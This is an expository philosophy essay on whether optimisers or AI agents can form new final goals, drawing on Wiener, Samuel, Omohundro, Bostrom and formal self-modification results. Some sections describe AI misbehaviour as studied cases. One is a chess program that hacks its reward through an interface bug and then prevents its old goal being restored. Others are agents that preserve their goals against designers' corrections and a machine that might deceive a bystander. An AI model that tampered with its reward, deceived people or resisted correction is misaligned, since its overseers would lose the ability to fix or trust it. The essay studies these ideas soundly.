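# Can Optimisation Produce a New Objective? Supplied Goals, Self-Chosen Values and the Regress of Standards

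## The argument, its terms and three senses of producing an objective

Economists, biologists and computer scientists describe many processes as optimisation, a search through options for the one that does best on some measure. A firm looks for the cheapest way to ship its goods. A chess program searches millions of positions for the move most likely to win. In both cases somebody decided what counts as doing well before the search began, and the search does not change it. A short argument suggests that such a process could not produce a new measure of its own. It selects things by the measure it already has, so it would select a new measure only if the new one did well on the old one. The new measure would then be just a means of doing well by the old measure.

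People seem to form new objectives, which should be impossible if the argument is right. A banker might decide at forty that money was never worth the hours, and retrain as a nurse. Her friends would say that she has changed what she lives for, not just found a better way to get what she always wanted. Yet she too began with standards that came from evolution, parents and schooling, and she presumably used some of them to decide. If the argument applies to the machine, it is not obvious why the banker would be an exception.

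### Objectives, optimisers and goals

A program that plans car journeys takes a start and a destination, generates possible routes, estimates how many minutes each would take and shows the driver the quickest. Travel time is the program's objective, meaning a measure that ranks possible outcomes or actions as better or worse. The program is an optimiser, a process that searches among candidates and keeps those that score higher on an objective. Travel time is a supplied objective because the programmers, not the planner, chose it. No part of the program evaluates whether travel time is what matters. If the driver would rather see the coast, the planner cannot take this into account until someone represents views of the coast as a number and adds it to the measure.

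The measure M gives each candidate x a score M(x), and the optimiser looks for the highest-scoring x it can find. For the planner, M(x) is minus the number of minutes. People often have a machine search a large space of attempted solutions because they cannot solve the problem themselves, so an optimiser can easily surprise the people who supplied its objective.

Philosophers sort goals by why an agent has them. A final goal (also a final end or final value) is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues because it serves some further goal. The driver wants to avoid the ring road in order to reach the hospital, and wants to reach the hospital in order to see her sister. She may want to see her sister for no further reason at all. Instrumental goals come and go with circumstances. When an accident blocks a bridge, the planner stops steering towards the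 bridge and steers towards the tunnel, while its ranking by travel time stays as it was. (To speak of a planner's goals is only to describe what its selections tend towards. It implies no desires.)

A standard is anything that can be used to judge something better or worse, such as a rule of politeness or a number of minutes. An objective is a standard stated as a measure. A higher-order standard is one used to choose between other standards. For example, a transport committee might use the effect on public health to decide whether the planner should rank routes by time or by fuel.

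### The argument in numbered premises

Suppose now that the planner can rewrite the part of its own code that ranks routes. It looks as if it could give itself a new objective. The argument that it could not do so, in the sense that matters, has four premises:

1. The process ranks candidates only by their scores on a supplied measure, M.
2. To author a measure is to select it over other measures for a reason.
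3. The only reasons the process has are scores on M.
4. A measure selected for its score on M serves M, and is a means to it.

Therefore the process cannot create a new standard. If it selects some measure N, it does so because of N's score on M, so N is another means of getting what M already ranked highest.

Let x(N) be the route that comes first when the planner ranks by N. Scored on M, adopting N is worth M(x(N)). If the search is perfect and adopting a measure has no effects except through the route it picks, M(x(N)) can never exceed M(x(M)), because ranking by M finds the route that scores highest on M. No rival measure can then do better than M when judged by M. A rival can do better if the search is imperfect. Distance is quicker to compute than travel time, so a planner with a slow processor might get drivers home sooner by ranking on distance. It would have adopted a different measure,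 but in order to save drivers time.

Each premise leaves something to dispute. Premise 1 stipulates a kind of process but leaves open whether a brain, a learning program or an evolving population is one. Premise 2 excludes accidents. If an electrical fault made the planner rank routes by the number of left turns, the planner would have a new objective that nobody, including the planner, had authored. The premise also excludes a person who commits herself to an ultimate value for no prior reason, so those who think such a commitment could still be hers will reject the premise.

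The argument depends mainly on premise 3, which moves from what the process responds to, as described in premise 1, to what reasons the process has. Anyone who thinks that all reasons derive from what an agent already pursues will accept that step easily, and Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means rather than ends and Hume's claim that reason serves the passions both support it. But if some reasons hold regardless of what an agent pursues, the planner may have a reason to spare a quiet street from traffic and lack the ability to respond to it. On this second view, the question is whether an optimiser could acquire that ability.

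Premise 4 is the easiest to accept too quickly. It is true when a measure is selected, but a measure selected as a means can stay in place after it has stopped being one. If a new motorway makes a longer route the quickest and nobody updates the slow planner, the planner will go on ranking routes by distance.

### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

Ada Lovelace remarked in 1843 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine could not originate anything, and Alan Turing answered her in 1950. A 1960 exchange in the journal *Science* is closer to the numbered argument, because by then some programs revised their own measures.

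Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living organisms and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected outright the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. The historian Sungook Hong, in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (2004), treats the article as the beginning of a new conception of the relationship between people and machines.

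Wiener's main exhibit was a program that played checkers. The simplest game-playing machine scores each possible move with fixed weights, roughly

score = a × (pieces gained or lost) + b × (command of the pieces) + c × (mobility),

and makes the move with the highest score. An opponent soon finds such a machine rigid. A learning machine stops playing from time to time and goes back over the record of past games, looking for the weights that would have corresponded best to games won as opposed to games lost or drawn. Then it plays on with the new weights. After 10 to 20 hours of this, Wiener reported, the checkers program could clearly outplay the person who had programmed it. For Wiener this was originality, and it extended beyond unforeseen tactics to the detailed weighting of the machine's strategy.

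The weighting ranks moves as better or worse, so it is an objective in the sense defined above, and the program arrived at it without being given it. But the program chose its weights by how well they fit won games. People had chosen winning as the goal. They had also supplied the list of factors to weigh, which Wiener acknowledged as a limitation. The best early example of a machine revising its own measure therefore also illustrates premise 4.

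Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose checkers program came to play better than he did, disagreed with the moral Wiener drew. In his reply, published in *Science* on 16 September 1960 and excerpted on Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he denied that a machine has a will and insisted that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He held that any intentions a machine appears to have are either the programmer's, specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer also wrote. This is nearly the distinction between final and instrumental goals, with all the final goals belonging to humans. The exception for malfunctions has a counterpart in premise 2, according to which a fault cannot author anything.

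Samuel's principle also applies to programs that rewrite their own rules. Such a program still needs a procedure for the rewriting, and if a programmer wrote that procedure, the new rules still derive, less directly, from the programmer's intentions. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) gives a modern version limited to elementary machines, whose intent it calls a proxy for some human's. An automatic gearbox, for example, selects among gear ratios as its inventor intended, even long after the inventor has died.

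Wiener and Samuel disagreed about less than their tone suggests. Wiener's warnings do not depend on machines acquiring purposes of their own. In one, a machine trained on war games wins a nominal victory on points but the nation does not survive, because the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted. In another, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles. Both machines achieve the objective they were given, and Wiener concluded that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine" is the one we really desire. Samuel (1981), commenting on an earlier paper of Wiener's, complained of an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation in Wiener's later work, but quoted with approval his earlier view that the machine's dangers come from our own stupidities and not from any independent will.

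One passage in Wiener's article goes further. Wiener compared the intelligent machine to a slave and argued that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together, since a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a less intelligent Roman master. The comparison assumes that the machine has purposes of its own, as the Greek did before he was enslaved, but where a machine would get such purposes is the question at issue.

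### The regress of standards and the parity claim

Suppose the planner did choose travel time, perhaps because an earlier version of it compared several measures and found that ranking by minutes kept the most customers. In that case, it chose M by its score on another measure, M′, the number of customers kept. If the programmers supplied M′, the planner's choice still rests on a supplied objective, one level up. If the planner chose M′, it did so by some further measure, M″, which must also have been either supplied or chosen. This is the regress of standards, the series that arises if every standard must be chosen, or justified, by a further standard.

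Choosing a standard is different from justifying it. The history of how an agent came by its standard can end in a plain fact, such as a programmer's decision or an inherited instinct, but a justification that ends in such a fact seems incomplete. Philosophers have proposed several ways to end the regress of justifications, including a standard that needs no support and a set of standards that support one another.

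Wiener noticed a similar series of levels in how chess players choose a policy. Above tactics is strategy, then the considerations that go into choosing a strategy, then the question of how much of the past is still relevant to those considerations, and so on. He compared the levels to Bertrand Russell's hierarchy of classes, classes of classes and so on, and thought that searching for the best policy at all levels together was futile and could lead only to confusion. The resemblance to the regress of standards is only partial. Every level in Wiener's series serves the same end, winning at chess, so a player can stop when further thought is no longer worth the effort. In the regress of standards, each level is used to judge the end below it, so there is no fixed end by which to decide when to stop.

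The regress also applies to humans. Someone who gives up one value for another usually has a reason, that reason usually appeals to something else she values, and she did not choose all of her values without relying on values she already had. The parity claim is that whatever stops an optimiser from authoring its objective also stops humans from authoring their values. Some people conclude that nobody authors their values and that anyone who feels they have done so is mistaken. Others are sure that people author at least some of their values, and infer that one of the argument's premises must be false.

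Samuel anticipated the claim. He wrote that to think a machine could have a will, one must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and human action is as mechanical as the machine's. He plainly expected readers to reject both. But a reader who accepts that human action is mechanical, in the sense that its causes always have earlier causes, will ask why such causes could not produce a will. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* holds that intentions appear free and autonomous, in humans as in machines, as long as they ultimately come from within. This leaves open whether coming from within is enough for authorship, since it concerns only how intentions appear.

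### Output, replacement and authority

Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "produce a new objective", which covers at least three different achievements.

In the output sense, a process produces a new objective by creating another system, or a part of a system, that pursues it. Suppose the company stops writing planners by hand. Instead, it generates thousands at random and keeps the one that gets test drivers across one city fastest. The quick routes in that city happen to have few turns, and the winning planner ranks routes by counting turns. In another city, where the route with the fewest turns runs through a congested centre, the same planner sends drivers into the congestion. The company's search selected planners by travel time throughout, yet it produced a planner whose objective is fewer turns, which nobody supplied. Researchers call this a learned objective, meaning one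 that a trained or evolved system pursues and that may differ from the objective used to select the system.

The four premises do little to exclude this. A defender of the argument can fairly answer that the search did not author the turn-counting measure, because it selected a planner for its speed and never compared measures. But the defender then concedes that optimisation can give rise to new objectives, and must rely on a stricter sense of "produce". The originality Wiener described in the weighting of strategy belongs at this level, and Samuel's denial of a will does not contradict it.

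In the replacement sense, a process produces a new objective when it stops being guided by the old one and is guided by another instead. The company's search did not do this, since it would rank the next batch of planners by travel time again. Suppose, though, that the city closes its fast roads to any planner that ranks by travel time but leaves them open to planners that rank by safety. If the planner that can rewrite itself can predict the effect of this rule, it will find that it can get drivers home soonest by becoming a planner that ranks by safety. It makes the switch because of M, but M plays no part in what it does afterwards. If the city later drops the rule, the planner will go on ranking by safety.

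The arithmetic given earlier does not rule this out, because here adopting a measure changes which roads are open. Premise 4 explains why the planner switched, but not what guides it afterwards. So the argument does not show that replacement is impossible, but it does make replacement look rare, since an optimiser would abandon its objective only in the unusual case where doing so scores well on that objective. It also seems to exclude the kind of replacement people care about most, in which someone gives up an aim because it was not worth having. Wiener thought that the human brain depends on a capacity "to modify itself into a new machine", though he did not say by what standard the brain would choose which machine to become.

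In the authority sense, which is stricter still, a process produces a new objective only if it has reason to answer to that objective and the objective is rightly its own. The planner that now ranks routes by safety does not obviously qualify, because it changed in response to a city rule and would have ranked routes by the number of billboards along the way if the city had required that instead. The argument is most persuasive in this sense, because premises 2 and 3 are about reasons and authority requires reasons.

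*Autonomy, Authenticity, Authorship and Intention in computer generated art* (2019), which discusses software that makes pictures, suggests one thing that might be missing. Human artists can decide not to make art, or not to be artists at all, whereas a program written to generate art has no choice but to generate it. The paper also makes the comparison with slavery, describing software as born into its makers' service. Being able to give up an activity does seem to be part of having its standards as one's own. But it can hardly be all of it, since an artist who gives up painting presumably does so because something else has come to seem better, and one can ask where that further standard came from.

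The strength of the parity claim also depends on the sense. People clearly produce new objectives in the output sense, since parents raise children who want quite different things from life, and founders set up institutions that outgrow their original aims. The banker who became a nurse seems to have produced a new objective in the replacement sense too. It is much harder to say whether her new values have any authority for her beyond having come later than the old ones.

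## Why an agent that judges by its final goal keeps that goal

A planner that ranks everything by travel time will seldom find that it can save time by ranking things another way. Writers on advanced AI have generalised this into the claim that a rational agent never changes its final goal. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, a critic of the claim, named the reasoning behind it the finality argument in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020).

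He states it in two ways. In the argument from consequences, a rational agent evaluates every action, including changing its final goal, by the final goal it currently has. An agent that stops pursuing a goal is less likely to achieve it, so it judges the change to be bad and does not make it. In the argument from rank, a change of goal needs a justification that only a higher-ranking goal could provide. By definition, nothing ranks above a final goal, so changing it cannot be justified.

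Totschnig treats these as two formulations of one argument, but they rest on different premises. The argument from consequences depends on the factual claim that dropping a goal makes it harder to achieve, which is false in some situations. The argument from rank does not depend on that claim, but it leaves out a possible warrant. If dropping the final goal would promote that goal, then the goal itself warrants dropping it, and the agent needs no higher standard. The argument from rank does seem to rule out an agent's concluding that its final goal is a bad one, because the agent has no standard by which to judge it bad.

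The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument from consequences influential in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), where he argued that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function is an objective that scores outcomes with numbers. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short presentation, he explained that a change to a system's software affects everything it does afterwards, so even a slight error in its goals would cause endless losses as judged by its present goals. He imagined an agent that loves books but acquires the goal of burning them, through a mutation or at the suggestion of a malicious arsonist. The agent would then work against its original goal.

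In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) called an agent's tendency to preserve its final goal "goal-content integrity", and listed it among the instrumental goals that agents with very different final goals would share. He also defended the orthogonality thesis, that an agent's level of intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which does not include a view on whether a goal is worth pursuing.

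### Paperclips, staples and a paying bystander

Suppose a machine's final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, the stock example in this literature. It can keep this goal or rewrite itself to pursue staples instead. A bystander may also offer it 200 paperclips if it switches.

| Option | Paperclips | Staples |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal | 100 | 0 |
| Switch to staples | 5 | 100 |
| Switch to staples and collect the payment | 205 | 100 |

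Without the bystander, keeping the goal scores 100 against 5 for switching if one counts paperclips, and switching scores 100 against 0 for keeping it if one counts staples. The outcomes are the same in both comparisons, so the verdict depends on which function scores them. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, use a similar example to explain why a machine usually keeps its old goal. A machine considering the switch still has that goal, so it compares the two goals by the number of paperclips each would lead to.

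The bystander's offer changes which choice is better, as the city's rule about fast roads did for the planner. With the offer, switching produces 205 paperclips instead of 100, so a machine that maximises paperclips will turn itself into one that is indifferent to them. Miller and colleagues argue more generally that a rational machine should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to produce a better result by its current function.

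The machine would do better still to take the payment and keep making paperclips, which would bring it 300, and it would do so if it could fool the bystander. That is why Miller and colleagues think such changes will usually happen only where other agents can at least partly observe what a machine is pursuing and the machine has reason to care how they treat it.

### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

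Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out mathematically how much depends on which function does the scoring. In one of their models an agent acts in steps, and at each step it both does something in the world and picks the utility function it will have at the next step. The function u gives every step a score between 0 and 1. The agent adds the scores up, counting later ones for less by means of a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

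value = u(step 1) + γ × u(step 2) + γ² × u(step 3) + …

The sum cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ). The paper compares three kinds of agent, which differ in how they forecast and score future steps.

A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. It does best by installing a function that always returns 1, since this guarantees the maximum sum. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the proof with a program whose reward depends on winning at chess. The program discovers a bug in the text interface for submitting moves that lets it enter a command setting its utility to 1. It then no longer needs to win at chess, only to prevent anyone from restoring the old function.

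An ignorant agent scores the future by its current function, but predicts that future as if its current policy will keep choosing its actions even after it modifies itself. In the staples example (without the bystander), it would expect 100 paperclips whether or not it switched. The proof shows that self-modification doesn't change the value such an agent calculates. It therefore has no motive to rewrite itself or to avoid doing so, and may wreck itself by accident.

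A realistic agent also scores the future by its current function, but it correctly forecasts that a modified version of itself would act on the modified goal. It expects 5 paperclips if it switches, so it declines. The theorem is that if the agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. To prove this, suppose the agent has chosen optimally so far and is considering a successor policy that would act badly, by the original function, after some possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation at least a small probability, so this successor has a lower expected score than one that would act well in all cases, and the agent does not choose it. The same reasoning applies at each later step.

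The theorem of Everitt and colleagues still allows many rewrites, such as replacing slow code with faster code that behaves the same way. It strengthens an earlier result in Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), which covered an agent that rewrites itself only for a strict gain. The newer theorem also covers an agent that breaks ties however it likes.

They concede that the good performance of realistic agents is nearly tautological, because these agents score everything by the original function from the start. The result about hedonistic agents is more informative, because a hedonistic agent may plan just as well as a realistic one and still throw away the goal its designers gave it. Intelligence alone is therefore not enough for an agent to keep its goal. The agent must also evaluate the future in a particular way, which the designer supplies in these models.

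A defender of the finality argument could reply that the hedonistic agent never changed its final goal, because it was pursuing a high score all along. Miller and colleagues say something similar about machines that tamper with the internal meter recording their success: people had been wrong about the machine's final goal. This seems a fair description of the chess program. But if we can always posit a deeper goal that a change served, no change could count against the argument, and "a rational agent never changes its final goal" would only be a rule for using the words "final goal".

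The theorem also does not conflict with the bystander's 205 paperclips. Everitt and colleagues assume that rewriting itself can affect what the agent observes next only through the agent's later actions. The bystander violates this assumption by rewarding the rewriting directly.

### When the old goal favours a new one

Omohundro described three exceptions, which he called odd cases, where an agent might change its utility function. The function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the length of time that the function stored in the machine equals zero. It might take up so much memory that the agent gains by deleting the parts it never expects to use. In the third case, which he credited to Carl Shulman, an agent that comes to value retribution for its own sake, and lets others see this, may deter an attacker who would otherwise have dismissed its threats as empty.

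Bostrom lists four reasons an agent might change its final goals. He too includes storage costs. Under social signalling, he describes an agent that makes keeping its commitments a final goal so that others will make deals with it. An agent may also want to satisfy or frustrate other agents' preferences about its goals. Finally, it may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that acts out of compassion. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds a case similar to the bystander's offer, in which criminal systems accept law-abiding terms in their utility functions to avoid prison.

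Miller and colleagues think the social cases would be common wherever several agents have comparable power. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that would visibly hate to receive less than $80 will probably get its $80, though two such agents would get nothing. An agent far stronger than everybody around it can ignore these bargaining effects and keep its goal. So even if the finality argument holds for a machine that is alone and dominant, it may fail for the same machine among agents of comparable power.

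Another of their scenarios shows how far an agent could drift. A paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance. To make it binding, each adopts a function that values both products equally, expecting this to produce more of its own product. They then meet a stronger power that values thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree because, by their shared function, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip in the universe. The former paperclip maximiser now works against paperclips, although it approved each change by the function it had at the time. It could have prevented this by including in the first change an aversion to any further change that scored worse on its original function, but allies would then have had less reason to trust it. The argument from consequences applies to one decision at a time and doesn't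 guarantee where a series of decisions will end.

Still, these cases don't contradict the argument from rank. None of the agents gives up a goal because it has come to think the goal isn't worth having. The one that wants to be compassionate already prefers compassion. Bostrom offers a harder case from human life. Some people decide to have a child, foreseeing that they will come to value the child for its own sake, though they may not even like children now. He suggests that a further final value might explain the decision, such as wanting to be the kind of person who cares about someone in that way.

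*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that it would not be irrational for an agent to abandon its goal, even if no goal supports the switch. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the ends it has. A machine that abandons paperclips at noon no longer has that end in the afternoon, so it does not then neglect any means that it ought to take. One can object that it still had the goal at the moment of abandoning it, when keeping the goal was a means to more paperclips. Even if the switch would not be irrational, a machine that always takes the option with the most paperclips will not make it, because it will not choose 5 paperclips over 100. The finality argument is therefore better supported as a description of such machines than as a claim about rational agents in general.

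### What a goal means and whether it is valid

Totschnig considers the objection that people change their ultimate goals, but admits that his opponents have an answer. They say that human motives are a muddle left by evolution and upbringing, so people who reorient their lives may never have had a final goal. He instead bases his argument on two ways in which an agent's goal depends on its understanding of the world.

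The objection about meaning builds on *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016), which asks what a paperclip maximiser would count as a paperclip. Do staples qualify, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips in a computer simulation? The most awkward case is an object that looks just like the clips on our desks but could never hold paper, because the machine has used up all the paper and people to make more of these objects. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the machine has reason to stop well short of converting the whole planet into paperclips.

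Petersen allowed that a sufficiently precise goal might escape the problem, for example one that specified an object's alloy, shape and size but not its purpose. Totschnig thinks this concession unnecessary, because technical terms get their meaning from other terms, and all of them rest on scientific theories that could turn out to be wrong. The definition of a metre, for instance, relies on light, vacuum and the second. Someone told today to maximise phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed escaped from burning things, would have to decide whether to declare the task impossible or work out what the people who set it would have wanted had they known better. In his view, an agent that reinterprets its goal as it learns is, for all practical purposes, determining its own goal.

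The objection is right that the finality argument cannot guarantee stable behaviour. The argument concerns a choice between goals, whereas a machine that revises its idea of a paperclip has only changed its mind about what its goal requires. Bostrom noted that an agent might change how it represents its goal when its picture of what the world contains changes. But the machine may also have a motive to prevent the revision. Everitt and colleagues point out that if learning alters an agent's utility function, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. By the same reasoning, a machine with a definite rule for counting paperclips would protect that rule. Only a machine whose rule was vague to begin with would have nothing definite to protect, and so no such reason to resist reinterpreting it. Even then, the reinterpretation may not amount to self-determination.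 If a machine's goal mentions phlogiston and it works out what the people who set the goal would have wanted, it is still deferring to them.

The objection about validity goes further, and Totschnig considers it decisive. He argues that a machine with general intelligence would understand what goals are and what its own goal means. It would know that a goal has force only because of some value or principle it serves. So it would pursue a goal its makers gave it only if that goal seemed valid in light of the values it recognised. He expects such a machine to change its original goal once it finds value, whether in the objective world, reason, evolution or its own will.

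This seems to assume a higher-order standard that, according to the argument from rank, the agent lacks. If the machine already acts on some value by which it can judge paperclips not worth making, then paperclips were never its final goal, and the finality argument applies to that value instead. If it acts on no such value, it can know that nothing justifies making paperclips and still make them, because that knowledge does not change how many paperclips each option yields. Bostrom anticipated this second possibility. He wrote that even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a machine could have superb instrumental rationality and lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

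Totschnig could answer that recognising a goal as groundless is enough to loosen its hold, with no further value at work. That would be a real alternative, but it says that beliefs about validity can move an agent by themselves, which is what his opponents dispute. They in turn take for granted that only the score on the current goal can move it. This is the step in premise 3 from what a process responds to, to what reasons it has, and neither side argues the other out of its position. The objection is weakest if value comes from the agent's own will. A machine that looked into its will for guidance might find paperclips there and feel confirmed. (Whether an agent can learn a final value, and whether it can be bound by a law it gives itself, are large questions in their own right.)

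### Imperfect reasoners and outside interference

Louise Dennis replied to Totschnig from a computer science perspective in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020). She agrees that machines may well change their goals, but for more mundane reasons. Not every AI system has a quantity to maximise. In some branches of the field, a goal is a state of affairs that a system either achieves or doesn't, such as having enough paperclips. These systems need not have a final goal, though they also lack an agreed method of acquiring new goals.

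Dennis also sketches how a computer scientist might build the values that the objection about validity calls for. The machine's utility functions would form a hierarchy, with serving humanity at the top and making paperclips lower down. When the machine judged that the world had enough paperclips, it would use the top function to select something else to maximise. This fits the first half of the dilemma above, since the machine uses a standard it keeps to decide when to stop making paperclips. Dennis doubts that keeping this standard disqualifies the machine from full autonomy, and says many lay people would call its behaviour fully autonomous.

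She mainly objects that the finality argument describes a perfect reasoner. Real systems have limited time and memory, and may settle for an option that is good enough or prefer a safe option to the one with the highest expected score. For such systems, she writes, the argument "begins to collapse". This seems too strong for a single decision. Suppose the paperclip machine accepts the first option it finds that is worth at least 90 paperclips. It might then accept a change of goal that would lead to 95 paperclips, but not one that would lead to 5.

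Over many decisions, however, small tolerances can have large effects. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, extended the model of Everitt and colleagues to agents whose choices may fall short of the best by up to a small amount ε. By step t, such an agent's self-modifications may have cost it as much as

ε / γ^(t − 1)

in value by its original goal, up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). The cause is discounting. A successor that behaves well for a long time and disastrously afterwards costs very little by today's reckoning, so it can slip through the tolerance. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the most an agent can attain is 10, and the possible loss reaches all of it by step 67. This is the worst case and not a forecast. It contrasts, though, with what Tětek and colleagues found for agents that optimise perfectly with slightly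 wrong beliefs or a slightly wrong utility function. Those agents lose something too, but the ability to rewrite themselves does not make the loss grow over time.

That result does not cover all of Dennis's concern, because she pointed out that no agent has a perfect model of the world. An agent that never chooses an action it believes will change its utility function might still choose one that does. In these formal models, self-modification is a separate, labelled part of each action, so the agent always knows when it is rewriting itself. But a robot could damage its own memory by driving into a rock, and that action would have no such label.

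The goal can also change without any choice by the agent. Everitt and colleagues leave out changes that other people make, whereas Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied environments that can read and rewrite an agent's program. Training can also alter what a system pursues. The finality argument implies at most that an agent will resist such interference if it sees it coming. Everitt and colleagues list this resistance as a drawback of realistic agents, because designers who got the first utility function wrong would want to correct it. But the resistance can fail. If the paperclip machine's owners reprogram it overnight to make staples, it will start the next day scoring its options by staples. If they then offer to restore its old goal, it will compare 100 staples with none and refuse.

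## Whether final ends can be learned or reasoned about

Reprogramming a machine gives it a new goal without teaching it anything. But the banker who became a nurse would probably say that she had found out what was worth doing, much as she might have found out that a colleague was dishonest. If she is right, an agent can acquire a new final end by learning or reasoning, which the finality argument appears to rule out. People who think she is wrong usually cite Aristotle and David Hume, though the two denied different things.

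### What Aristotle and Hume denied

Aristotle wrote in *Nicomachean Ethics* that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade. Each assumes the end and works backwards through the means to it until he reaches something he can do now. Aristotle added that people who deliberated about everything would never stop. In another passage, which Moen (2012) quotes in *Is Life the Ultimate Value?*, he argued that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, the series would have no limit and desire would be empty. This argument shows at most that we pursue something for no further reason, not that we must always pursue the same thing or that nobody could criticise us for pursuing it.

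*Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation About Ends* (Cammack, 2013) argues that Aristotle meant his claim that we do not deliberate about ends, but that he had a narrow idea of deliberation. It covers only practical matters in our power, so nobody deliberates about the solstices, and a Spartan does not deliberate about the best constitution for the Scythians. On her reading, we do not choose our ultimate ends because human nature gives them to us, but we can still think about them. When Aristotle inquires into happiness, he uses Greek verbs for examining, searching and defining, and never the verb for deliberating. *Function, Intuition and Ends in Aristotle's Ethics* (Majithia, 2006) similarly holds that for Aristotle we grasp ends by a kind of rational intuition that resembles seeing.

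Hume's denial goes further because it concerns reason as a whole. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he called reason the slave of the passions and argued that a passion can be unreasonable only if it is based on a belief in something that does not exist or leads us to choose means that will not achieve our end. Someone who fears a burglar after mistaking the sound of a cat for an intruder has an unreasonable passion of the first kind. If a passion has neither fault, Hume thought reason could neither justify nor condemn it, even if it were a preference for the destruction of the whole world over "the scratching of my finger".

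Hume did not claim that ends never change or that they are always selfish. Another of his examples is a man who accepts total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest unease. In his later *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume argued that reason shows us where actions lead, and a feeling for humanity makes us prefer the useful ones. Adrian Piper's *Hume on Rational Final Ends* illustrates a problem with his view using John Rawls's example of a man who wants nothing more than to count blades of grass. If the man has no false beliefs and counts efficiently, Hume would have no grounds for criticising him, although most people would think that something had gone wrong.

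Hume and Aristotle support the numbered argument to different degrees. If Hume is right, it is easy to accept premise 3, that an optimiser's only reasons are scores on the measure it already has. Aristotle, as Cammack reads him, gives that premise little support, since he thinks reason can grasp an end that we do not choose. His view better supports the parity claim, because on this reading no human chooses an ultimate end either.

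### Learning as correction

Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, restates the case against learning a final end in terms that fit machines. If a cosmic ray rearranged someone's brain and left her thinking more clearly, he argues, she would not have learned to do so, because learning needs feedback, a signal of the gap between how a system is doing and how it should be doing. Anything that learns must therefore already contain a standard of success. If a system adjusts its apparent final goal in response to such a signal, it is judging that goal by how well it meets the standard. Petersen concludes that the goal was only a means of meeting the standard, and that the standard was the real final goal.

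Ordinary machine learning fits this description. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, started with the rules of chess and played against itself for a few hours. It learned to value the queen above the knights because giving away the queen tends to lead to defeat. But it will sacrifice the queen whenever that wins the game. The value it learned for the queen was an estimate of how much the piece helps it win, like the weights in the checkers program that impressed Wiener.

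Petersen explains why a system can learn goals of this intermediate kind. The goal "gather the purple berries" directs an animal's movements, but it also includes a guess that purple berries are nourishing, which experience can show to be wrong. A final goal directs action without including a guess that the action serves anything else, so experience has nothing to correct. Bostrom made a related point in *Superintelligence* (2014) about reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour to collect more of some reward. The system improves its estimates of what leads to reward, while the function that defines the reward stays fixed.

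The argument is weak where it infers that a system pursues a goal for the sake of some standard because it corrects the goal by that standard. Both are true of AlphaZero, which judges every move by its prospects of winning. But only the first might be true of an agent that used a standard to settle on a goal and then stopped consulting it. A goal can also be so vague that an agent has beliefs about what it requires, and experience can correct those beliefs. Petersen answers the argument in this second way.

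### An agent that does not know its own goal

Bostrom describes a machine whose goal is to realise whatever values someone has written down and sealed in an envelope. The machine cannot open the envelope, so it has to work out what the writer probably wrote. It considers many candidate utility functions and estimates how likely each is to be the correct one. The test of correctness is what Bostrom calls the value criterion, which here is simply matching the contents of the envelope. The machine then scores a possible world w by averaging the candidates:

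value of w = U₁(w) × P₁(w) + U₂(w) × P₂(w) + …

U₁(w) is the score the first candidate gives to world w, and P₁(w) is the probability that it meets the criterion, given that the world is w.

Suppose there are three candidates. One scores worlds by their trees, another by their libraries and the third by their paperclips. The machine first gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, which for simplicity don't depend on the project it carries out. It then learns that the writer was a librarian who disliked the countryside, and revises the probabilities to 20%, 70% and 10%.

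| Project | Tree score | Library score | Paperclip score | Value at first | Value after the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant a forest | 8 | 2 | 0 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| Build a library | 1 | 9 | 0 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Open a paperclip factory | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The forest's first value, for example, is 0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 5.4. After the discovery, the machine stops planting and starts building. Its criterion has not changed, and each project still has the same score under each candidate, though an observer might say that the machine has given up one final value for another. If it later found that it had confused the writer with her sister, it would go back to planting. Bostrom therefore writes that learning "changes only the AI's beliefs about the goal". Petersen accepts this description and adds that such a machine's real final goal seems to be the value criterion.

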